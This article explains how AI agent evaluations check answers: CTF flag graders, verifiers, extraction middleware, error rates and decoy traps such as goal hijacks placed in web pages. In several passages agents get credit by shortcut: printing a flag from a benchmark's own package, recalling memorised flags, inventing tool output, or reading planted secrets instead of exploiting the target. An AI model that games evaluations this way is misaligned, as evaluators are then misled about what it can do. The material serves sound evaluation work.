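# Automated answer checking in AI agent evaluations: rejecting decoys and wrong answers, and what happens when the grader accepts them

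## How an agent's answer is checked, and the two ways a check can be wrong

In an evaluation of an AI agent, a language model works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company database, and a program then marks the result right or wrong. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, records them and handles the submission. Developers compare agents on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks. The main score is usually the share of tasks marked right, so it depends on the checking program as well as on the agent.

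*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines terms that much of the field uses. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at a task, and a transcript is the complete record of a trial. A grader is the logic that scores the agent's performance. The guide also distinguishes the outcome of a trial from what the agent reports. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

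### One submission from start to finish

The simplest case is a capture-the-flag (CTF) security challenge, in which the solver attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a secret string, the flag. In an invented example, the system is a small web shop with a flaw in its login form. At the start of each trial, the harness generates a random flag, say `CTF{7c1e94b0d2fa}`, and stores it in the shop's database. The task text gives the shop's address and a sample flag, `CTF{example_flag}`, to show the format. The designers have also planted a fake flag, `CTF{b03d6e51}`, in a comment in the source of the shop's help page. The sample flag and the fake flag are both decoys. A decoy is any wrong answer, or pointer to one, that looks right, whether planted or there by accident.

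A trial might then run as follows.

1. The agent reads the task and makes a tool call, a command that fetches the help page.
2. The harness runs the command and returns the source of the page. This text is the tool output, and the fake flag is in it.
3. Code in the harness searches the tool output for anything of the form `CTF{...}`. Such code is middleware if every tool call or tool output passes through it, whether or not the agent asks for it. The fake flag matches, which makes it a candidate answer: a string that may be the answer and that nobody has submitted yet.
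4. A verifier, meaning a check before submission, decides whether to send the candidate. A simple verifier drops any string that also occurs in the task text. That rule would stop the sample flag, but the fake flag gets through. A stricter verifier also looks at provenance, the steps in the agent's record that produced the answer. It would reject a string that any visitor could read on a public page.
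5. With the stricter verifier in place the agent carries on, gets past the login form with a crafted input, reads the database and finds a second candidate. The verifier accepts it and the harness submits it.
6. The grader, the check on the submission itself, compares the string with the reference answer, which is the flag the harness stored at the start. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

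*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on eleven web challenges much like this one. Each trial had a fresh flag, and the prompt stated the expected format. In the trap condition, code in the challenge's web server (the paper's "middleware", which sits outside the harness) inserted misleading text into ordinary pages, such as "Flags should look like: CTF{b7e2bf90}". A separate service held the true flag and alone determined the score, so a fake flag could waste an agent's time but never count as a solve.

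Benchmarks differ in how the agent submits its answer to the grader. In *AICrypto* (2025), a cryptography benchmark, the agent saves the flag to a file and asks for verification, and the grader compares the file with the correct flag. In *AIRTBench* (2025), where agents attack AI systems, the agent sends the flag to a web service, which reports whether it is correct.

Many tasks have no secret string. The reference answer may instead be a file or the final state a database should reach, and the grader may run tests on code the agent wrote. When no fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that serves as verifier or grader.

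### False positives and false negatives

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for a sound evaluation. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the check returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. A check can violate outcome validity by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive), such as the fake flag at step 4, or by rejecting a right one (a false negative), as when an exact-match grader fails the real flag because the agent typed a full stop after it.

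Suppose 100 submissions reach a grader, 40 of them right and 60 wrong, with these invented results:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 36 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Answer is wrong | 6 (false positives) | 54 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The true-positive rate, T, is the share of right answers that the check accepts, here 36 out of 40, or 0.9. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 6 out of 60, or 0.1. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that accepts everything has a T of 1 and one that rejects everything has an F of 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, defines the error rates in the same way, as probabilities conditional on whether the answer is right or wrong. The false-negative rate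 is the probability that the check rejects a right answer, or 1 − T.

Published percentages do not always follow that definition. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives counts for 500 answers to mathematics problems. A rule-based checker produced no false positives and 52 false negatives, one of which was rejecting 0.028672 when the reference answer was the equal fraction 448/15625. A model judge produced 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. The paper reports the 168 as a rate of 33.6%, which is a share of all 500 answers. The share of wrong answers that the model judge accepted must be higher. If half of the 500 were wrong, F would be 67%. Gupta and Joshi repeat the 33.6% in their survey, next to rates that use the conditional definition.

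Someone also has to decide what counts as "right" before any of these numbers can be calculated. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The same applies to a real flag that the agent recovered without the intended attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) looks for such cases by tracing each recovered flag's provenance through the agent's record.

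Some papers use the two terms the other way round. For a tool that looks for faults, a "positive" is a detected fault, so a false positive is a good item that the tool wrongly flags. The conflict is clearest in research on automatic program repair, where a patch that passes a project's tests but is still wrong is called "overfitting". *Invalidator* (2023) and *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning with Attributed Patch Semantic Graph for Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (2025) both count a correct patch labelled "overfitting" as a false positive. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) calls the same error a false negative, which agrees with the table above. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI assistance in economic theory, calls a flaw that the checker misses a "false negative" and considers it the more dangerous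 error; in the table it would be a false positive. *E-valuator* (2025) uses "false alarm" for a successful run that a check flags as a failure, which the table counts as a false negative.

False-positive rates can differ in denominator as well as direction. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers on clean copies of scientific papers and defines the false-positive rate as the share of flags that a panel judges clearly false. On machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false positives from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the denominator is the number of programs that pass their hidden tests, and an automated auditor flagged 20 of 150 (13.3%). The two 13% figures measure different things, and neither is an F as the table defines it.

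### Precision and base rates

The precision of a check is the share of accepted answers that are right, which is mostly what someone reading those answers wants to know. In the table it is 36 out of 42, or 86%. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, F, which is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts. An F of 10% does not mean that 90% of accepted answers are right, because precision also depends on how many of the answers being checked were right.

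Let p be the share of all answers that are right. The check accepts a fraction T of these, which contributes pT to the accepted pile. The remaining 1 − p are wrong, and the check accepts a fraction F of them. Hence

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

With p = 0.4, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 this gives 0.36 / 0.42, the 86% from the table.

If 1% of 10,000 claims are true, a check with T = 0.99 and F = 0.01 accepts 99 of the 100 true claims and 99 of the 9,900 false ones. Half of the accepted claims are false, although the check gives the right verdict 99% of the time. A useless check that rejected all 10,000 claims would also be right 99% of the time.

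Dolan-Gavitt, in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk for the security company XBOW, used a medical version of this calculation to explain why AI agents report so many security holes that do not exist. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate, a positive result means only about a 1% chance of having it. Real vulnerabilities are rare too. (In this field the fault is itself the answer, so "false positive" means a vulnerability that is not there under either convention.)

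The formula also shows that when right answers are scarce and T is already high, a designer can improve precision much more by lowering F than by raising T. For the 10,000 claims, raising T from 0.99 to 1 moves precision only from 50% to 50.3%. To reach a precision of 99% with T unchanged, F has to fall from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand. The number of right answers accepted for each wrong one is p/(1 − p) times T/F. When right answers are scarce, the first factor is small, and because T cannot exceed 1, only a very low F can make up for it. If T equals F, the check carries no information, and precision is p.

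In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge that read the task and the final screenshot of an agent's run and gave a one-word verdict. They used it on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, and on ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software.

| | Runs that were right (p) | T | F | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 44.3% | 75.0% | 27.9% | 68.2% |
| ScienceBoard | 23.7% | 60.0% | 24.8% | 42.9% |

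The judge accepted a slightly smaller share of the wrong runs on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, yet more than half of the runs it accepted there were failures. This is mainly because a smaller share of the ScienceBoard runs were right; the judge's lower T had little effect. With ScienceBoard's T and F but OSWorld's share of right runs, the formula gives a precision of 66%, so the difference in the share of right runs accounts for about 23 of the 25 points between the two benchmarks. Precision on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the same judge's precision on a harder one.

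These rates are only as accurate as the labels used to compute them. Sun and colleagues treated each benchmark's official grader as correct. When they examined the 28 false positives that their own, more elaborate verifier produced on OSWorld, they concluded that in about 18 the agent had succeeded and the official grader was wrong to fail it.

### What a verifier and a grader have to work with

Grading is easy in the web shop challenge because the grader has the reference answer. The flag's twelve random hexadecimal digits allow about 280 trillion possibilities, so an agent is very unlikely to guess it, and exact comparison accepts practically no wrong string. The verifier has the task text, the format and the agent's record. It should not have the flag, because a copy inside the harness could leak, and Zhu and colleagues recommend isolating agents completely from the reference answers.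 The verifier must instead rely on indirect signs such as provenance, or on evidence from the agent that it can test. When the signs are inconclusive, the verifier that Sun and colleagues built can abstain, as it did on 22% of the OSWorld runs.

The line between grader and verifier is less sharp in practice. Golinelli and colleagues let agents submit a candidate answer, learn whether it was correct and continue, so their grader also served as a verifier with perfect information. Many graders can't check an answer as fully as a flag checker can. A test suite, for example, covers only some of what a program should do. The literature also uses "verifier" loosely. Gupta and Joshi use it for the program that scores a finished response, which is a grader by the definitions above.

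Verifier errors and grader errors have different consequences. If the web shop challenge allows only one submission, a verifier that accepts the fake flag ends the trial with a score of 0, even if the agent was a few steps from the real one. If the agent can retry without penalty, the same error causes only a short delay. A false negative is worse in that case, because the verifier withholds the real flag and the agent may use its remaining budget looking for something else. If the grader requires an exact match, it will reject any wrong string the verifier accepts, so the verifier's error can't earn the agent a point. No later check catches the grader's own errors, so they directly affect scores and rankings. Gupta and Joshi found that when developers also train a model on the verdicts, the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

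Adding a second check can make up for a low base rate if the two checks err independently. In the case of the 10,000 claims, the first check leaves 198, half of them true. A second, independent check with the same T and F would raise precision to 99% and lose only one more true claim. But the errors of two checks are often correlated. The fake flag has the right format, so it passes any number of checks that look only at format. Model judges can also share errors. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes.

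## Finding candidate answers in tool output

In the web shop trial, middleware searched the help page's source for strings of the form `CTF{...}` and picked up the fake flag as a candidate answer. Code like this takes only a few dozen lines, but how well it works depends on whether the harness already has the answer.

### How the middleware works

In the harness, a function called the tool executor runs each tool call and returns the output. The simplest way to add middleware is to replace that function with a wrapper that takes the same inputs and returns the same outputs. The agent receives the same output as before, and no tool call can bypass the search. For each call, the wrapper does the following.

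1. It passes the call to the original executor and waits for the raw output.
2. It scans that output before any other code shortens or summarises it for the model.
3. It extracts every match. For this it usually uses a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings.
4. It drops strings that it has already seen, because the agent may fetch the same page many times.
5. It records where each new string came from: the task, the tool call, the command or web address, and the position in the output.
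6. It hands the new candidates to the verifier, or straight to the grader if there is no verifier, and returns the output to the agent.

*CTF Harness Engineering*, an unsigned course page, describes a basic version, and the accompanying *Lab Specification* has sample code that shows how easily steps 4 and 5 can go wrong. The code starts a new list of seen strings at every scan, so it removes duplicates only within a single output. The submission code in the same exercise locks a challenge after five wrong attempts. If a website has a decoy in its footer and the verifier lets it through, five page loads are enough to lock the challenge before the agent reaches the real flag.

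The sample code records only the challenge the agent was working on, which is not enough to establish where a candidate answer came from. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports a run on InterCode-CTF, a CTF benchmark, in which the agent was working on task 16 but used the website address from task 54 and found the real flag for task 54. Recording the web address as well as the task number would reveal this mistake.

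The alternative to middleware is to have the agent submit its own answer. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) describes this setup in InterCode-CTF. A file called `challenge.json` holds the task description and the correct flag, the environment builds the prompt from the file, and the agent submits its answer through a tool named CheckFlag. The agent has to notice the flag, copy it exactly and remember to call the tool, and it can fail at any of these steps, especially in a long run where the flag is one line among thousands. Middleware doesn't depend on the agent's attention, but it picks up every string that looks like a flag, including many that the agent would have ignored.

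### Searching for the shape of an answer

In a live contest, the harness has no copy of the flag. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) ran agents in five public contests held in 2025, all on the open-source platform CTFd. The agents shared one team account to avoid distorting the public scoreboard. They sent their candidate flags to a proxy, a program between the agents and the contest server, which forwarded only the first correct submission for each challenge. Until the first solve, only the contest server could check a flag. After that, the proxy had the answer and checked submissions itself.

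The proxy also kept a separate record of solved challenges for each agent. On a shared account, CTFd can reply that a challenge is "already solved", and the course page advises treating this reply as "correct". That is reasonable for a team that only wants points, but in an evaluation without separate records, it could credit one agent with another agent's solve.

A harness that doesn't hold the answer can search only for its shape. Take the pattern `flag\{[A-Za-z0-9_-]{8,128}\}`, which is almost the same as the one on the course page. It matches the text `flag{`, then 8 to 128 characters that are each a letter, digit, underscore or hyphen, then a closing brace. Suppose these four strings turn up in tool outputs:

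| String in the output | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `flag{example_flag}` | Placeholder from the task text | Match |
| `flag{4dm1n_p4n3l}` | Decoy planted by the designers | Match |
| `flag{y0u_g0t_1t!}` | Real flag | Missed, because `!` is not a permitted character |
| `ZmxhZ3tyMzRsX3MzY3IzdH0=` | The real flag `flag{r34l_s3cr3t}` in base64, a common way of encoding data as plain text | Missed, because the text `flag{` does not appear |

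On these strings the pattern has a true-positive rate of 0 and a false-positive rate of 1, the worst possible result. The example is contrived to produce this, but none of the four strings is unusual.

A looser pattern, `flag\{[^}]+\}`, allows any characters up to the closing brace and so finds the third string. It also matches `flag{...}`, a common way of stating the format in a task description, which the stricter pattern rejects. The course page warns that an extractor may submit `flag{example}` from the task text, but its own pattern would miss that string, and any real flag of the same length, because the seven letters of "example" fall short of the pattern's minimum. The page's default patterns match `flag{` in any mixture of capitals and small letters, or `CTF{` in capitals, so they would miss every flag in a contest that uses the prefix `csawctf{`. The contest's rules are the best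 source for the pattern, if they state the format precisely.

For base64, the middleware can decode anything that looks encoded and apply the pattern to the result. This adds few false matches, because arbitrary data very rarely decodes to text beginning with `flag{`. Treating the encoded string itself as a flag is much riskier, since web pages and cookies often contain base64 strings.

In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that mistake when they ran 13 open-source frameworks for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The targets came from the XBOW benchmark, a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Eight of the 13 frameworks reported a false flag on at least one challenge. Some reported base64 strings or text in a similar format as the flag, and some stopped early because the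 framework wrongly marked the job as done. The problem persisted when Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 replaced the underlying DeepSeek model. Peng and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, since a better model can't repair a framework whose own code stops the run at the wrong string.

### Searching for a planted secret

Evaluators who build the target themselves can plant a flag and have the harness search for that exact string. Narisetty and Kore (2026) used this method to test Mako, a web-hacking agent from the security company LaunchSafe, on the 104 XBOW applications. For each run, the harness builds the target with a new flag, `FLAG{` followed by 32 random hexadecimal digits and a closing brace. It waits until the application responds, runs the agent and then tears the target down. A wrapper around the tool executor scans every raw tool result for the planted flag. The agent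 can call `report_finding` to announce success, but the announcement alone earns no credit. Narisetty and Kore report that Mako obtained the flag from all 104 applications.

An exact search can't match placeholders or planted decoys. An invented flag is also very unlikely to match, since 32 hexadecimal digits allow 16³² = 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, equally likely flags. Narisetty and Kore therefore put the probability of a false positive at no more than 2⁻¹²⁸. This bound applies to a single guess. An agent could print many guesses and the scanner would check them all, so the bound for m different guesses is m/2¹²⁸. For a trillion guesses, that is about 3 in 10²⁷.

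The flag also has to be new for each run. The harness creates it after the tools are complete and the model's training has ended, so neither the tools nor the training data can contain it. Fixed, public flags lack this protection. In a controlled test, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* asked an agent to submit flags for InterCode-CTF without solving the tasks. The agent gave the right flag for nine tasks within 12 turns per task, probably because part of the benchmark was in the model's training data. A grader that compared these answers with the reference would have accepted all nine.

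Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, used a slightly different method on the same XBOW applications. They too planted a fresh random flag, but they counted a run as solved only if its transcript contained a string whose hash matched the flag's. A hash is a short fingerprint of a string that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A scorer that stores only the hash can't leak the flag. But because it can't search the transcript for the flag directly, it has to extract possible flags, normally by their format, and hash each one. The evaluators chose the format, so this is safe as long as the flag appears in its original form.

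The transcript includes the agent's own words as well as the tool outputs, so if the flags were fixed, an agent could score by writing one from memory. A fresh flag prevents this, but Dhakal and colleagues point out that the agent may still remember the challenge. A model that has read a published solution may already know which input field to attack.

### Flags that the scan or the agent misses

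An exact search can also miss a real flag. Like a search by shape, it looks for an unbroken string in a single tool output, and some attacks never produce one. In a blind SQL injection, the attacker can't see the database's contents, so it uses a series of yes-or-no queries to recover a secret one character at a time. If the agent sends these queries separately and assembles the flag in its reasoning, no tool output contains the whole flag. The search does find the flag if the agent writes a script that assembles the characters and prints the result.

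Truncation can have the same effect. Suppose a harness keeps only the first 10,000 characters of each output and scans those. It will miss any flag that comes later, and if the cut falls in the middle of a flag, the scanned text ends with something like `flag{4dm1n_p4`, with no closing brace. Scanning the raw output avoids this. When a tool returns its output in pieces, the middleware can keep the end of each piece and join it to the start of the next.

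A harness that holds the secret can also compute its encoded forms in advance and search for those. Hexadecimal needs one extra search string if the harness ignores case. Base64 needs three, because it encodes bytes in groups of three and the result depends on where in a group the secret starts.

The scan also has to cover every tool whose output might contain the answer. On one XBOW challenge, Mako could run a command on the target but could not see the output in the web page. After that failure, Mako's self-evolution loop, which automatically builds new tools, produced one that made the target send the output to an outside server, and the flag arrived there. Middleware that checked only web responses would have missed it.

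The simplest remedy in all these cases is to give the agent a submission tool in addition to the scan. If the flag is random and newly generated for each run, a correct submission is strong evidence that the agent obtained it during that run. Mako's rule against trusting the agent's word is right for a bare claim of success, but an agent that states the 32 digits has shown that it has the flag.

The opposite failure occurs when the flag appears in the output but the agent doesn't notice it. Suppose an agent breaks into a database, prints 5,000 rows, overlooks the flag in row 3,112 and reports failure. Under Dhakal and colleagues' rule, the run can count as solved because the flag is in the transcript. InterCode-CTF would give the run no credit because the agent never called CheckFlag. Both verdicts are defensible, since the agent carried out the attack but did not recover the secret. The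 right score depends on which of the two the benchmark is meant to measure. Evaluators can avoid choosing by recording both results.

### Whether a flag in the output proves an exploit

Narisetty and Kore also claim that a flag in a tool result implies genuine exploitation, because the XBOW applications release the flag only after a complete attack and never show it in a publicly served file, a banner or a configuration file. The flag's randomness rules out guessing and memory, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have reached the flag by an easier route.

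On other benchmarks, a correct flag in tool output does not show that the agent attacked the target. Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search and ran it on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of past contest challenges with fixed flags. On a challenge called "1nsayne", the agent read the benchmark's documentation, installed its Python package, loaded the entry for the challenge and printed the flag, all without attacking anything. The flag was correct and appeared in genuine tool output, so a search for either the flag format or the exact flag would have found it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* traces other correct flags to an online solution or to the model's own reasoning.

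A fresh flag would have made the Python package useless, because the package would have contained an old one. But the harness must put the current flag somewhere to plant it, perhaps in a configuration file, an environment variable or a build command. An agent that can read the flag there doesn't need to exploit the vulnerability. InterCode-CTF's `challenge.json` would be such a place if the agent could open it. The XBOW applications run in Docker, software that isolates programs in containers, and an agent with access to Docker's control interface could open the target's container and read the flag directly. Dhakal and colleagues therefore ran their agents in a restricted environment that hid the host machine and the Docker interface and exposed the target only as a web address.

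For XBOW the claim is plausible, since Mako also starts with only a web address. But Narisetty and Kore changed some of the targets. About 42 of the 104 did not build or run on their computers, and they repaired these without altering the applications or the flags. In XBEN-092 they also opened a network port that the published version keeps closed, arguing that the service's own access rules make no sense unless outsiders can reach it. They may well be right, but the open port gave the agent a way in that the published version doesn't offer. A direct test would be to send an ordinary web crawler, with no attack tools, to every repaired target and scan what it collects for the planted flag. If the flag turned up, the claim would be false for that target.

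Even a genuine exploit may be weak evidence of the agent's own skill. About 50 of Mako's roughly 180 tools were created or substantially changed during the testing campaign. When Mako failed on a challenge, its self-evolution loop produced a better tool and tried it on the same application. On the eight hardest challenges, the median solve took two turns, in most cases one call to a purpose-built tool and one to report the result. Narisetty and Kore acknowledge that some tools contain knowledge of particular applications, and they leave performance on unfamiliar ones to future work. They also took the turn counts from successful runs, and Mako solved a few challenges in one run but failed them in another. Its score of 104 out of 104 is therefore not comparable with a score from a single pass. Dhakal and colleagues ran Codex, a general-purpose coding agent, with GPT-5.5, and it solved 96 of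 the 104 challenges in each of two passes and 99 in at least one.

A flag can also appear in tool output because the agent or a person put it there. The command `echo 'flag{my_best_guess}'` produces output that matches the pattern. A website that repeats search terms on its results page does the same if the agent searches for a flag-shaped string. An exact search for a freshly generated flag ignores both strings. If the flag is fixed and somebody already knows it, neither pattern matching nor exact search helps.

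Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, found such submissions in a student contest they organise, where teams use language models to help solve challenges. One challenge, "obligatory-rsa", used two keys for RSA, an encryption scheme that is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. The two keys shared a prime, which makes both easy to break. A submitted script correctly found the shared prime, factored both numbers and checked the private keys. But its last line printed a flag that somebody had typed into the script, not one produced by the earlier steps. The judges could not tell whether the team had worked out the flag elsewhere or copied it from a published solution, so they excluded the submission.

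The organisers counted eight invalid submissions, two in 2024 and six in 2025. The total includes both typed-in flags and runs in which people gave a supposedly autonomous agent hints about the solution. Xi and colleagues caught these cases because their rules require complete conversation logs or agent records, and they check that the flag follows from the recorded steps. They had particular reason to check because the challenge files in the contest's main track included the correct flags so that teams could verify their answers. In a separate beginners' track, 14 of the 18 teams built safeguards into their agents, such as blocking direct reads of the flag.

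Software can do part of this checking. A wrapper around the tool executor receives both the agent's commands and their outputs, so it can search both for the flag. If the flag appears in a command or script before it has appeared in any output, printing it doesn't show that the script solved the challenge. This check fails if the script stores the flag in encoded form. A stronger check is to encrypt a new random flag with the same flawed keys and run the submitted script again. A script with a typed-in answer will print the old flag instead of the new one.

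## Decoy answers and what they do to agents

Security teams planted decoys long before AI agents existed. A honeypot is a system with no real purpose, so anyone who uses it is probably an intruder. A honeytoken is a piece of data that works the same way, such as a fake password that a company adds to a password file to detect anyone who tries it. *Optional Traps* (2026) gives this history and notes that few studies of deception and AI agents include a control condition without the deception. Without a control, nobody can tell whether a decoy caused a failure or the agent would have failed anyway. AgentLSD and ATOBench, the two main experiments in this section, both include a control.

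### Kinds of decoy and the checks that remove them

Three checks can stop a decoy. The first compares the answer with the reference and rejects any wrong string, but only the grader should have access to the reference. The second is a source rule, which accepts a string only if it came from the right place, such as the target's output, and not from the task text or the agent's own commands. The third reruns the steps that produced the answer, if possible with a new flag.

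| Kind of decoy | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder or format example | `flag{...}` in the task text or the agent's notes | Source rule |
| Planted fake answer | The fake flag on the web shop's help page | Comparison with the reference, or a repeat with a new flag, since the fake one stays the same |
| False message of success | A page on the target that announces "flag accepted" | Source rule: only the grader's own reply counts |
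| Decoy route or file | A link to a fake admin page | None of the three, because there is no answer to check |
| Near-miss answer | The right answer to a slightly different question | Comparison with the reference, or a repeat that checks each condition in the question |

Placeholders can come from the agent as well as from the task. Peng and colleagues describe a penetration-testing framework that searched the model's own text for flags, found `flag{...}` and ended the run, although the model had not treated it as the answer. Another framework picked up the same placeholder and submitted it automatically. A third, SickHackShark, had already combined the two weaknesses that its challenge required. It then uploaded a test file containing the made-up string `flag{ssti_flag}` and mistook it for the real flag when the server displayed it. The string appeared in the target's output, so a rule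 that checks a flag's source must also check whether the agent sent it there first.

Agents also sometimes write lines that look like tool output without calling a tool, which *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes as "soliloquizing". A source rule stops this if the harness checks its own record of tool calls rather than the text of the conversation.

The home page of one XBOW application contains a planted decoy, a base64 string that decodes to `{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}`. Three of the 13 frameworks that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false flag on this challenge, typically because they decoded the string and stopped. A format check would have rejected the decoy because it lacks the word "flag" before the brace, but a rule that accepts anything from the target's output would have accepted it.

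Decoy routes and files use up the agent's time. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of attack with planted falsehoods. One test put false statements in search results, and the other added fake papers to a citation network so that agents went round in circles. The paper concludes that resistance to one attack barely predicts resistance to the other, but its headline figures only weakly support this. Llama-3-70B hardly followed any citations, which leaves four models to compare. Of those, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests, with 36.2% wrong verdicts and 25.3% of runs entering the fake network. Qwen2.5-72B did worst on both, with 76.2% and 96.1%. All the models date from 2024, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

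Near-miss answers are the hardest to filter because the evidence they come from is real. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied them in search agents, which answer questions by looking things up. For each benchmark question, they wrote a similar question with a different answer, and they supplemented the agent's search results with documents that correctly answered the similar question. In their illustration, an agent asked for the official winner of the Best Picture award finds a true statement about the film initially announced as the winner, and gives that film's title as its answer.

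Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. It fell most for Tongyi DeepResearch on XBench, from 69.3% to 52.0%, where the agent gave the neighbouring answer in 27.0% of runs. The main results don't include the same rate for runs without the added documents, so the agent might have made some of these mistakes anyway.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The share of runs that gave the neighbouring answer fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. Most of the runs that no longer gave the neighbouring answer apparently gave another wrong answer instead.

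### AgentLSD: the same challenge with and without a trap

Golinelli and colleagues wrote all 11 of their web challenges for the study and did not release them before the trials, so no model could have memorised a solution. The challenges cover seven classes of vulnerability. Five of the six models (Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-Coder-Next, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma-4 31B and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) ran on local servers, and the researchers reached the sixth, GPT-5, over the internet. Each trial allowed 30 minutes and 200 turns (calls to the model), and the agents received no warning about traps.

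In the clean phase, each local model attempted every challenge five times with each of two prompts, a short default one and a longer one that suggested a method. GPT-5 used only the default prompt. There were 605 clean trials in total, 550 by the local models and 55 by GPT-5. With the default prompt, the agents captured 136 of 330 possible flags, or 41%. GPT-5 captured the most, 32 out of 55, and Gemma came next with 28. No model solved the hardest challenge.

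For the trap phase, the researchers dropped four challenges that agents had rarely solved and kept the three strongest local models. Each trial added one of 14 traps to the challenge's web pages and left the vulnerability, the solution and the flag check unchanged. The three models made 2,940 attempts. GPT-5 was expensive to run, so it faced only the five traps that had hurt the local models most, in 121 attempts. The total was 3,061. The traps belong to five families:

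| Family | Traps | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | 4 | Replace the agent's goal with a false one | A note that the admin area is at `/admin/console/login` |
| False authority | 1 | Make a useless hint look official | An instruction to visit `/setup` for details |
| False validation | 3 | Make a wrong answer look confirmed | A false statement of the flag format, with a fake flag |
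| Exploration bait | 3 | Advertise something that seems worth opening | A notice that a backup configuration file exists |
| Time sink | 3 | Add pointless things to investigate | `param=8f6389d1` |

When an agent captured the flag despite a trap, it typically needed about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens, the word fragments a model produces while working out what to do. The effect varied widely. Gemma normally solved one easy database challenge in about 10 turns. A fake error page from the false-validation family added 39 turns, though Gemma still solved the challenge in all five trials. On another challenge, involving a flaw in XML handling, the same trap cut DeepSeek's solves from five out of five to two out of five.

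Goal hijacks and exploration bait reduced solve rates the most. GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds of its clean solves to these two families, DeepSeek lost a smaller share, and Gemma lost almost none. GPT-5 also lost some solves, but it was tested only on the most harmful traps, so its result is not comparable with the others.

The researchers also logged every request to a decoy address. The last column below is a weighted average of the two columns before it, calculated on the assumption that the log covers the same five challenges and default prompt as the clean results.

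| Model | Solved, clean | Runs that requested a decoy | Solved after requesting one | Solved without requesting one | Solved with traps, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 22 of 25 (88%) | 39% | 70% | 92% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 24 of 25 (96%) | 57% | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19 of 25 (76%) | 47% | 28% | 65% | 48% |

DeepSeek requested decoys most often and solved just as many challenges when it did. GPT-OSS spent a median of about 14 steps on decoy addresses, against about 4 for the other two. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on avoiding decoys than on abandoning them quickly. The results are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, because an agent that is already stuck has more time to request a decoy. GPT-OSS may have been stuck in some of its failed attempts before it first requested one.

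An agent that avoids a decoy has not necessarily recognized it as one. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted correct solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, one of their test environments, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. Agents that overlook useful information this often will also overlook some decoys.

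### How far the AgentLSD results can be trusted

Five trials per combination of model, challenge and trap are too few to judge a single trap. An agent with a true solve rate of 60%, with or without the trap, would still solve at least four of five clean trials and at most two of five trapped ones about 11% of the time. DeepSeek's drop from four solves to two on the easy database challenge, when given a false flag format, is therefore weak evidence on its own. All 14 traps also share five clean trials as their baseline, so if the agent was lucky in those, every trap on that challenge looks harmful.

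A second problem is selection, because Golinelli and colleagues calculate the change in flag captures only for pairs of model and challenge with at least one clean success. This restriction makes sense, since a trap can't lower a solve rate of zero, but the restriction can exaggerate a drop. If every pair had a true solve rate of 20%, about 67% of them would have at least one success in five clean trials, and the average clean solve rate in that group would be about 30%. When the agents tried again with a harmless trap, the average would return to 20%, and the trap would appear to have cut solves by a third.

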